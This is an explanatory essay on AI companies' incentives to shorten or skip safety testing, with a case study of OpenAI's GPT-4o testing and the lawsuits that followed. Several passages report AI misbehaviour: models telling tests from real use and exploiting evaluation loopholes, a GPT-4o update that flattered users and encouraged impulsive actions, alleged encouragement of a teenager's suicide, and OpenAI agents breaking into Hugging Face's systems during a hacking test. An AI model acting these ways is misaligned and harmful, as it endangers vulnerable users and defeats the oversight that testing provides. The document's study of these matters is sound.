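# Why AI companies have reasons to shorten, screen or drop safety testing, and what keeps it in place

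## Why testing for danger costs a company time and creates evidence

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others), run these evaluations before releasing a new model. They usually publish some account of the results in a system card (some firms call it a model card), a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Many also have a safety framework, a written policy on which test results call for which safeguards, or for a halt. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary.

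Because so much of the testing is voluntary, the burden it puts on a company matters. Testing takes staff time and computing power, but its other effects probably matter more to the company. A good evaluation can delay a launch or find a problem that someone must then fix, and it leaves records that courts, regulators and reporters may later read.

### What the tests involve and who bears their cost

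The quickest evaluations are sets of questions with known answers, for example on laboratory technique or software vulnerabilities, which a script can put to a model in hours. Red-teaming takes longer because specialists spend days or weeks trying to make the model do things its developer has forbidden. Other tests give the model tools, a simulated computer network and a goal, and record what it does. The slowest are uplift studies, which compare a group of people who attempt a task with the model's help to a group who attempt it without. Developers often test both with and without safeguards, to separate what the model can do from what an ordinary user could get it to do. They may also have to repeat tests late in the process, because a model can keep changing until shortly before release and early results may not hold for the final version.

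Reassuring results are hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A hurried test may also find nothing because the testers did not try hard enough. Many results are inconclusive. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Even an inconclusive result can be expensive, because someone has to build, test and maintain those safeguards.

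The developer's own staff run most of the tests. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety claims, also examine some models, usually with the time and access the developer allows. Both groups report their findings, but senior executives normally decide on the launch. They weigh the findings against everything else that affects the release date, sometimes with a review by an internal committee or the board.

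The product team bears most of the cost of waiting. It has a launch date, commitments to customers and revenue targets. A week's delay shows up in its figures, but no one's figures include the harm that testing prevented. Most of the people it would have hurt never learn of it, and many were never customers, such as a hospital whose network a criminal would have attacked with the model's help. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. The company also benefits from testing by avoiding lawsuits and protecting its reputation, but it gets only part of the benefit while bearing the whole cost of the delay.

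### What a week of delay is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a large AI developer takes in $70 billion a year. A week is then worth about $1.3 billion.

That is the company's total revenue, but a late launch affects only the part that depends on the new model, since subscribers keep paying for the existing models while they wait. Some of that revenue is delayed by a week rather than lost. If a new model raised revenue by a tenth (again an invented figure), a week's delay would postpone about $130 million of income. The lost profit would be smaller, because running the model for customers also costs money.

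This sum leaves out some of the cost of delay. A business customer choosing a supplier this month may sign with a rival and stay for years. Staff and chips busy with tests are unavailable for the next model. Investors notice which company is ahead. These effects are hard to price, and they could make a week of delay cost more than the revenue arithmetic implies, particularly when competitors release within days of each other. Still, the cost of a week or two of delay is limited for a firm of this size, and far less than the headline figure of $1.3 billion.

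### How a test result becomes evidence

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents. An AI company may have to hand over test logs, draft reports, spreadsheets, emails and chat messages in which engineers argued about a result. Regulators and state attorneys general can often subpoena similar material before anyone has sued. A judge may order the parties to keep documents confidential for a time, but what a lawyer shows a jury generally becomes public, as Meta's research on harm to its users did.

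The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, out of discovery. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If a model gave a tester working instructions for a weapon, the opposing lawyer can ask the tester under oath what the model produced, even if the tester's memo about it went only to the company's lawyers. Copying a lawyer into an email does not make it privileged, because courts look at whether the purpose was to get legal advice. Under the crime-fraud exception, a company also loses the privilege if it sought the advice to further a crime or fraud.

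Once the plaintiff has the records, what they do to the case depends on the claim.

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable firm would take against foreseeable harm. Under Judge Learned Hand's classic test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. An internal report that estimates how often a model fails, how bad the failure would be and what a fix would cost gives a plaintiff all three numbers.

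In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the seller knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users about it. If the seller recorded the danger before the sale, that record proves the seller knew, and the only remaining question is whether the warning was adequate.

A company's knowledge of a danger matters most for punitive damages, which are money awarded beyond the victim's loss to punish serious misconduct. The standard varies by state, but the plaintiff typically has to show something like conscious disregard of a known danger, which is very hard to do without documents. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards will be constitutional if they are much more than nine times the compensatory damages. Even within that limit, a written warning can multiply what a company pays.

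A firm gets little legal protection from avoiding tests so that it won't know about a danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a leading asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they have a duty to test their products as thoroughly as the danger warrants. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, likewise treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Some courts treat a failure to test as part of a negligence or defect claim rather than a separate claim, but the firm can be liable either way. Deliberately avoiding knowledge can be worse for the firm. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court equated knowledge with willful blindness, which it defined as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking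 deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

Not knowing about a danger still helps a defendant somewhat. The plaintiff must use expert witnesses to prove what a reasonable test would have shown, and the company's experts will dispute it. A jury that might punish a company for ignoring a known danger may only compensate the victim if the company overlooked it. AI companies can also dispute how far rules developed for physical goods apply to software. A company that doesn't test can therefore still be held liable, though probably for smaller awards, and its incentive to test depends on how much smaller they are.

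Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a similar problem. It bars plaintiffs from using repairs that a company made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The rule does not cover safety tests that a company ran before anyone was harmed.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a dangerous flaw with probability 0.2. All the figures here are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars. A test costs 5 and always finds the flaw. Fixing the flaw, including the delay, costs 40 and leaves a fifth of the harm. If the company releases the model without fixing the flaw, it pays damages of 100 when it did not know about the flaw and 300 when records show that it did.

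If the company does not test, it expects to pay 0.2 × 100 = 20.

If the company tests, it pays 5 for certain. With probability 0.2, it also pays 40 for the fix and then damages on the remaining fifth of the harm. Suppose first that records make no difference to damages. The damages are then a fifth of 100, or 20, so the expected cost of testing and fixing is 5 + 0.2 × (40 + 20) = 17. This is less than the expected cost of not testing, so the company tests.

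Including the records adds a fifth of 300, or 60, so testing and fixing now costs 5 + 0.2 × (40 + 60) = 25. The company does better by not testing, even though the flaw, the test and the fix are unchanged.

| Assumptions (millions of dollars) | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing and fixing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records do not raise damages | 20 | 17 | Test |
| Records raise damages to 300 | 20 | 25 | Do not test |
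| Records raise damages to 300, and untested firms pay 150 | 30 | 25 | Test |
| Records do not raise damages, but the fix and delay cost 60 | 20 | 21 | Do not test |
| Records do not raise damages, and the firm pays for only half the harm | 10 | 15 | Do not test |

The third row adds liability for failing to test. If courts made untested firms pay 150, not testing would cost 30, and testing would again be the better choice even with the record effect at full strength. In the fourth row, which has no record effect, raising the cost of the fix and its delay from 40 to 60 is enough to make testing the worse choice, so delay alone can change the decision. The last row adds the externality. Half the harm falls on people who never recover damages, so the company has too little to gain from preventing it.

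A general rule lies behind the table. Write p for the probability of a flaw, T for the cost of the test, F for the cost of the fix and delay, r for the share of harm that remains after the fix, D₀ for the damages an ignorant firm pays and D₁ for the damages a knowing firm pays. Testing is the cheaper choice when

D₀ > T/p + F + r × D₁.

With the original figures, the right-hand side is 25 + 40 + 0.2 × D₁, so records can raise damages to 175 before testing stops paying. If records raise them to 300, a firm will test only if it would face damages above 125 without testing. With a better fix that removed nine-tenths of the harm instead of four-fifths, testing would cost 19 even with damages of 300.

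The example leaves out a good deal. Real tests miss flaws and raise false alarms. Many harms never lead to a lawsuit because the victim cannot trace them to a model, and the largest might exceed what the company could pay with everything it owns. The example also omits fines, insurance, lost customers, anger among the company's own staff, and the commercial use of test results, which business customers may ask for before they buy.

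The most doubtful assumption is that a company that found a flaw and fixed most of it would still pay the full rate of 300 for what remained. A jury might well treat the same records as proof of care, in which case the company that tested would pay much less, and the record effect would shrink or reverse. The example also leaves out the benefit of a clean result. The test finds nothing four times out of five, and the company can then show that result in its defence if something else goes wrong.

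### When a written warning makes a firm more careful

Discoverable records can arguably make companies safer, and some people who worry about AI risk urge employees to put their concerns in writing for this reason. A company is more likely to lose in court, and to lose heavily, if someone had warned it in a document that the plaintiff can obtain. Its lawyers know this, so a single email describing a danger can turn a vague technical worry into a legal risk that managers have to deal with. The company may then drop the risky plan or pay for the fix.

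The figures above partly support this argument. If a company already knows about the flaw and records do not affect damages, fixing it costs 40 plus 20 in remaining damages, while leaving it alone costs 100, so the fix saves 40. If records raise damages to 300, fixing it costs 40 plus 60 in remaining damages, while leaving it alone costs 300, so the fix saves 200. The record effect makes the saving from repairing a known flaw five times as large, but it also makes the company unwilling to look for flaws.

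Which of these matters more in practice depends on how the company learns of the danger. An engineer's email, a user's complaint or an outside researcher's report can arrive whether or not management wants it, and once the danger is on record the company has more reason to fix it. An expensive evaluation happens only if somebody commissions it. The argument for written warnings is therefore stronger for dangers that employees come across in their work than for those that nobody will notice without months of deliberate testing. Several of the most serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons, seem closer to the second kind.

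Companies can also control what staff write down. They train employees to avoid legal language, to phone instead of emailing, or to send sensitive questions through lawyers, and they delete old messages on a schedule. Routine deletion is lawful until the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After that, destroying relevant records can bring sanctions, including an instruction that the jury may assume the records would have hurt the company's case. In the antitrust case over Google's search business, the US Justice Department complained that Google had trained employees to hold sensitive conversations in chats set to delete after 24 hours. Google answered that the department had not lost access to any material information and had shown no evidence of intentional destruction.

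An engineer who gave a warning only in conversation can still testify about it, but a manager can more easily claim to have forgotten a conversation than an email with his name on it. A concern that employees aren't allowed to write down is also less likely to reach the person in the company who could act on it.

### What economists have worked out about firms that prefer not to know

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied a related problem, whether a duty to publish what a firm learns about its product makes the firm learn less. In their model each firm makes a different product, which causes an expected harm h. The firm does not know h at first but can find it out at a cost k, which varies from firm to firm. Consumers know how harm is distributed across products, but they do not know h for a particular product or whether its maker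 has paid to find out. In the basic version firms pay nothing for the harm they cause, so bad news hurts them only through lost sales. A firm whose customers know h earns a profit π(h), which falls as h rises.

Suppose the law makes firms disclose whatever they find. A firm that looks then earns π(h), whether the news is good or bad. A firm that does not look earns π(E(h)), because consumers assume that its product is of average danger. Finding out is worth the difference between what the firm expects to earn in each case:

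E(π(h)) − π(E(h)).

If disclosure is voluntary in the model, firms publish good news and keep quiet about bad news. Consumers therefore put the expected harm of a silent firm's product at E(h|N), the average among all firms that have disclosed nothing, which is higher than the average for all products. They do not assume the worst, because some silent firms have not tested, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and hide among them. In earlier theory, every firm knew its own quality, so the best of the silent firms would always disclose, then the next best, until the worst had no better firms to hide among.

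Learning about its product is worth more to a firm under the voluntary rule than under the mandatory one, for two reasons. A firm that discovers bad news can stay quiet and earn π(E(h|N)), which is more than the π(h) it would earn under the mandatory rule. A firm that never looked earns less than it would under the mandatory rule, because consumers suspect it of hiding something. More firms therefore pay to learn about their products under the voluntary rule.

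Polinsky and Shavell find that either disclosure rule can leave society better off, and they could find no simple condition that decides between them. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms know, while voluntary disclosure gives firms more reason to learn about risks in the first place. The result is the same under negligence, where a firm pays only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for all harm however much care it took, the two rules become equivalent. Customers expect full compensation and so stop caring about h, while the firm still wants to know h because it has to set a price that covers the damages.

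The paper's model fits AI companies imperfectly. Its victims are customers, who can protect themselves by not buying, whereas many victims of a misused AI model would have no part in the sale. In its version of negligence, courts set the right standard and firms always meet it, so no firm ever pays damages and no jury triples an award because it read an incriminating memo. The record effect in the worked example is an additional deterrent to testing that is not in the paper. The paper's logic still applies to AI companies. Test results are worth less to a firm that cannot stay silent about bad ones, and discovery takes away its power to stay silent.

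The difficulty would disappear if a government could control how much firms test, and Polinsky and Shavell say that it should then require disclosure as well. But they doubt that regulators know enough to control testing well. US rules at the time required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. Regulators would have the same problem in writing a list of compulsory tests for AI models, which change much faster than bicycles or mattresses. Lawmakers can also offer a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability for a firm that meets stated conditions.

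Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, made a similar argument about companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring staff can deter some offences, but it also uncovers others for which the company will then be held liable. If the added penalties outweigh the benefit of preventing offences, the company does better by monitoring less. Treating companies more leniently if they police themselves is one way to restore their incentive to monitor.

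### Experiments on people who choose not to look

The economic models assume that firms act out of calculated self-interest, but laboratory experiments suggest that people avoid awkward information even when it is free and will never come up in court.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, designed the best-known of these. One participant, the dictator, chose between two options that paid him and an anonymous partner. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the partner $1, while option B gave each $5. When the dictators could see these payoffs, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the partner would get four more.

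In a second version the dictators did not know what the partner would receive. The payoffs were equally likely to be those just described or to have the partner's amounts swapped, so that A paid the partner $5 and B paid $1, making A better for both of them. The dictator's own payoffs did not change, and he could click a button for free to learn which situation he was in. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) recounts that 44% did not click. Of those, 86% chose A, which had an even chance of leaving the partner with $1. Among those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted, only 25% chose the selfish option. Overall, fair choices in the conflict case fell from 74% in the first version to 37% in the second.

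People may have avoided clicking because it was a nuisance, or because they tend to skip optional steps. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this with paper folders instead of a computer. Looking and not looking each meant opening one folder, so they took equal effort, and not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. The effect was stronger this time. When the payoffs were visible, 78% chose fairly. When they were hidden, 53% chose not to look, and only 22% chose fairly in the conflict case. The study had just 54 students, only some of whom made the decisions, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but it does make laziness a less convincing explanation.

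*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found a smaller effect in the same direction. When people could easily learn how their choice would affect someone else, 40% avoided the information, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people were given it. The drop in the 2007 experiment was 37 points. The participants in the pooled studies came overwhelmingly from Europe and the United States, as Big Think noted, and they made one-off decisions in laboratories.

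Researchers still disagree about why people stay ignorant. Vu and colleagues find evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves. Spiekermann raises the more charitable possibility that some people sincerely believe fairness requires less of them when they are uncertain. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, add that inattention may explain a sizable share of this ignorance. Across 14 studies, they found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, but the rate ranged from 16% to 73%, and some experiments found no effect.

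Unlike the students in the experiments, a company employs people whose job is to find problems, and it has legal duties. On the other hand, its tests are expensive, while the students could get their information for free, and Spiekermann points out that convenient beliefs are easier to keep when all of one's colleagues share them. An executive who would feel bound to postpone a launch after a bad test result may prefer not to order the test, even without any plan to deceive. The experiments make this plausible, but they do not measure how often it happens in companies.

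Grossman and Hua describe a 2014 experiment that varied what happened if participants did nothing. Participants stayed ignorant most often when doing nothing kept the payoffs hidden, less often when they had to choose actively, and least often when the payoffs appeared unless they asked not to see them. This last result hints at a roughly equivalent rule for AI developers, that every model goes through the full set of tests unless a named executive signs a waiver.

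## OpenAI's short tests of GPT-4o and the lawsuits that followed

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry their tests to meet the launch date. Bereaved families and state attorneys general have since repeated the account in lawsuits. The account is unusually detailed for a dispute inside an AI company, but much of it still rests on a few anonymous sources.

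### One week of tests

The tests came under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it. Before testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party to celebrate the launch. Testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's sources said.

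A representative of the preparedness team gave the Post a more favourable account. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking how it worked. He had anticipated the problem and raised it in April with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. They agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks so that it could start as soon as it had the final model, and it booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the results, that it would have little time to review them.

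OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future.

Everyone agrees that the tests took a week, but they disagree about whether that was enough. The fallback plan is probably the best point in OpenAI's favour, because a bad result could change what the company released even though the date was fixed. But the plan depended on testers recognising a bad result within days, and on a committee with little time agreeing with them. A clear failure might have triggered the plan, but an ambiguous result, which is common in this kind of testing, would have been much harder to act on.

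OpenAI also tested GPT-4o before and after that week. In the model's system card, published that August, OpenAI said that more than 100 outside red-teamers had worked on versions of the model from early March to late June. Some of that work came after the launch and concerned voice features that OpenAI released later. Still, "one week of testing" accurately describes only the catastrophic-risk evaluations of the final model.

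The team seems to have been short of time rather than money. A few hundred thousand dollars for evaluators is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and spending more would not have given the team another week, because the company's leaders had already set the deadline.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside testers now had only days to evaluate new models. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, and that sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One person testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, said that tests had been more thorough when the technology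 was less important, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

One of the more specific complaints was about fine-tuning, which means training a copy of a model further on relevant data. OpenAI had said it would test fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. This takes custom datasets and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. Another complaint was that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, which are versions saved before the model is finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

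OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that it had made testing more efficient by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that the company followed best practices and documented them openly.

The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat overstates how much testing time fell. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 described six months spent making it safer and better aligned, so that period included fixing problems as well as testing. GPT-4 also involved more unknowns, and testers could reuse what they had built for it on later models. Those models should therefore have needed less testing time, though these points alone can't show that a few days was enough.

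Competition gives a company a strong reason to stop testing early. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmark results into a single index. From February 2024 to June 2026, a model led that index for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, a developer that held back a finished model for six months, nearly four times as long, would often release it after several others had passed it. One extra week of testing would use up about a seventh of a typical lead.

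Epoch's seven-week figure is about models, though, and a model can lose the lead to its own maker's next release. Not all customers switch when the ranking changes, either. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much a company loses by delaying a release, but it probably does reflect what executives see when they decide whether to wait.

It is hard to tell how much time testers have had since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It expected that more effort would have drawn out better performance. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a broad set of outside tests for GPT-5, released that August, covering areas such as hacking, laboratory planning and deception. Outside groups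 got early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, access to the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI did not say how many days they had.

That post gives a duration only for the review of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and modify. Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing how OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it, and OpenAI changed its methods in response. The post also quotes testers' contracts, which require them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR's remark about o3 suggests that testers can still complain publicly about a lack of time, but outsiders cannot know what testers might have said if OpenAI did not review their publications.

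### What automation can and cannot speed up

For rare failures of a known kind, a day of automated testing can reveal more than weeks of manual testing. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, so testers need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000. A hundred people holding 20 conversations a day would take 15 days, while software might take a few hours.

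The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble the ones in which the failure happens, and that the software can detect the failure. Neither is likely for a danger that nobody has thought of. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the testing of GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week of testing would have missed them. Later testers can check for those capabilities with an automated test on the first day, but like the GPT-4 testers, they won't know in advance to look for new ones.

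Some work is also hard to shorten because people have to do it. An uplift study needs volunteers to attempt a task, sometimes over weeks. The gpt-oss review took weeks because experts had to read the methods, disagree with them and wait for changes. Companies can start such work early by using a checkpoint, but this helps only if the finished model behaves similarly.

OpenAI's claim that automation saves time is thus plausible for measuring known risks, but it gives much less reason to think that testers with a few days will notice something unexpected. Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update that illustrated the difference.

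### An update with good scores

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, which researchers call sycophancy. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and in May published a long account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

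This kind of training rewards a model for responses that score well on several signals. OpenAI had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

In OpenAI's usual checks before the launch, the update scored well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and released the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

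OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

OpenAI did not blame a shortage of time. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores, because the tests did not cover what was wrong. The people who noticed the problem had only their impressions as evidence, which a manager who wants to ship can easily discount when every test result is good. The new rule is meant to correct this by allowing such impressions to block a launch. Whether it works depends on how often executives accept a delay for that reason.

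### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the chatbot encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. No jury has yet considered these allegations.

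Part of the complaint concerns the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would unveil a new model the next day. Most of their claims about the tests follow the Post's article, but they go further on several points.

| Allegation about the launch | What the Post reported in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tested for one week | The evaluations took a week, as the preparedness team's representative confirmed |
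| OpenAI had planned months of evaluation | No mention of a longer plan |
| Altman moved the date to get ahead of Google | Leaders set a May date, with no mention of Google's event |
| Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time | Employees complained, with no mention of Altman overruling them |
| The rushed launch drove out Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist | OpenAI announced his departure the day after the launch, but he had been absent since Altman's reinstatement as chief executive in November 2023 |

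The Raines may be able to prove the additional claims. In a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, they said they expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to releasing GPT-4o and that Sutskever had quit over it. They will need documents or witnesses, because courts generally don't admit an anonymous newspaper quotation as proof of what it says.

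Connecting the short tests to Adam's death is a harder problem for them, because those tests concerned catastrophic risks. The framework's categories at the time were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act autonomously. Even with six months for those tests, a team might never have looked at how GPT-4o talked to a suicidal teenager over several months.

The Raines try to close this gap in two ways. They say OpenAI, in its haste, cut short its work on the Model Spec, the rulebook for how its models should behave, and left it contradictory. Under the May 2024 version, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users meant well. But elsewhere in the complaint, the Raines say OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm to keep users talking. Plaintiffs may argue alternative theories, but if OpenAI loosened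 the rules deliberately, more time would not have changed the outcome.

Their other argument, about the kind of test OpenAI used, seems stronger. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a test of whether it properly handled single-message requests for self-harm instructions. In the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, OpenAI also reported results from conversations with several turns, where GPT-4o scored 73.5%. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with isolated questions, although it had designed the product for long conversations. On the day they first sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer.

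The two scores don't measure how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use, since safety tests usually contain a high proportion of hard cases. They also come from different tests, so the fall may not be due to conversation length alone. Still, they suggest that the first test was too easy to reveal a weakness that mattered a great deal for this kind of user.

The Raines also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the update of 25 April 2025, which came two weeks after Adam died, so the quotation does not describe the version he used. It may still support a general claim that OpenAI failed to control flattery. Florida's attorney general later applied the same quotation to GPT-4o as a whole.

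OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death in its answer to the court in November 2025. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT and got around its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that his suicidal thoughts began before he started using ChatGPT. This defence is mostly about what caused the death. If a jury accepted it, OpenAI could win even if its tests had been too short.

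### Where the private cases stand

Many other families have made the same allegation about testing, often in nearly the same words. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the mother of a 24-year-old woman who died by suicide alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains the same allegation and the same remark about the launch party. The remark comes from one person who spoke to one newspaper in 2024, so its repetition across complaints doesn't independently confirm the story.

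Carrier is seeking punitive damages, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). The account of an overruled safety team matters more for punitive damages than for ordinary compensation, because a short test might be only careless, while an executive who refused his staff's request for more time would look much more like someone who had ignored a known danger.

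In February 2026 a California court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By June the proceeding included at least 18 related suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the proceeding. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge so that neither side has to repeat the same work, and it does not decide who is right.

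OpenAI has argued in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a "software based service" and not a product. Strict liability generally applies only to products, so if the court agreed, plaintiffs would have to rely more on negligence, which depends mainly on how much care a company took. OpenAI's testing could then become more important to the remaining claims.

A federal judge has also let a related case continue. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions, and their estates sued separately. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss his estate's suit because his mother's was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 because the allegations were different enough for both suits to proceed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.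 He made no finding on how OpenAI had tested its model.

### The states' suits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeats the story of the one-week evaluation, citing press articles that include Futurism's summary of the Post's report. It adds little evidence about the launch, but it lists selling a dangerous product without adequate safety testing as an unfair trade practice in itself, alongside failing to warn users and check their ages. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims in all, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

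A state that seeks civil penalties has to show that the practice was unfair or deceptive. It generally doesn't have to prove the weakest part of the families' cases, that a short test caused a particular death. The Florida statute sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so ignorance would be a weak defence here too. Two years earlier, Held had denied the underlying charge that OpenAI cut corners.

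Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not, and say it moved from one release to the next without enough testing. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Report, says they also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

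According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system was perfect, and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving its safeguards. OpenAI also offered to work with states on "realistic" AI policies. The reply doesn't address the charge about testing.

Iowa's suit in October 2026 included a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI in August, asking it to stop all the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. OpenAI thus faces complaints both that it tested ChatGPT too little and that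 it tested its agents recklessly. Both can be true, but a company that responded to the first complaint by running more tests of dangerous abilities would have to spend more on containing them to avoid the second.

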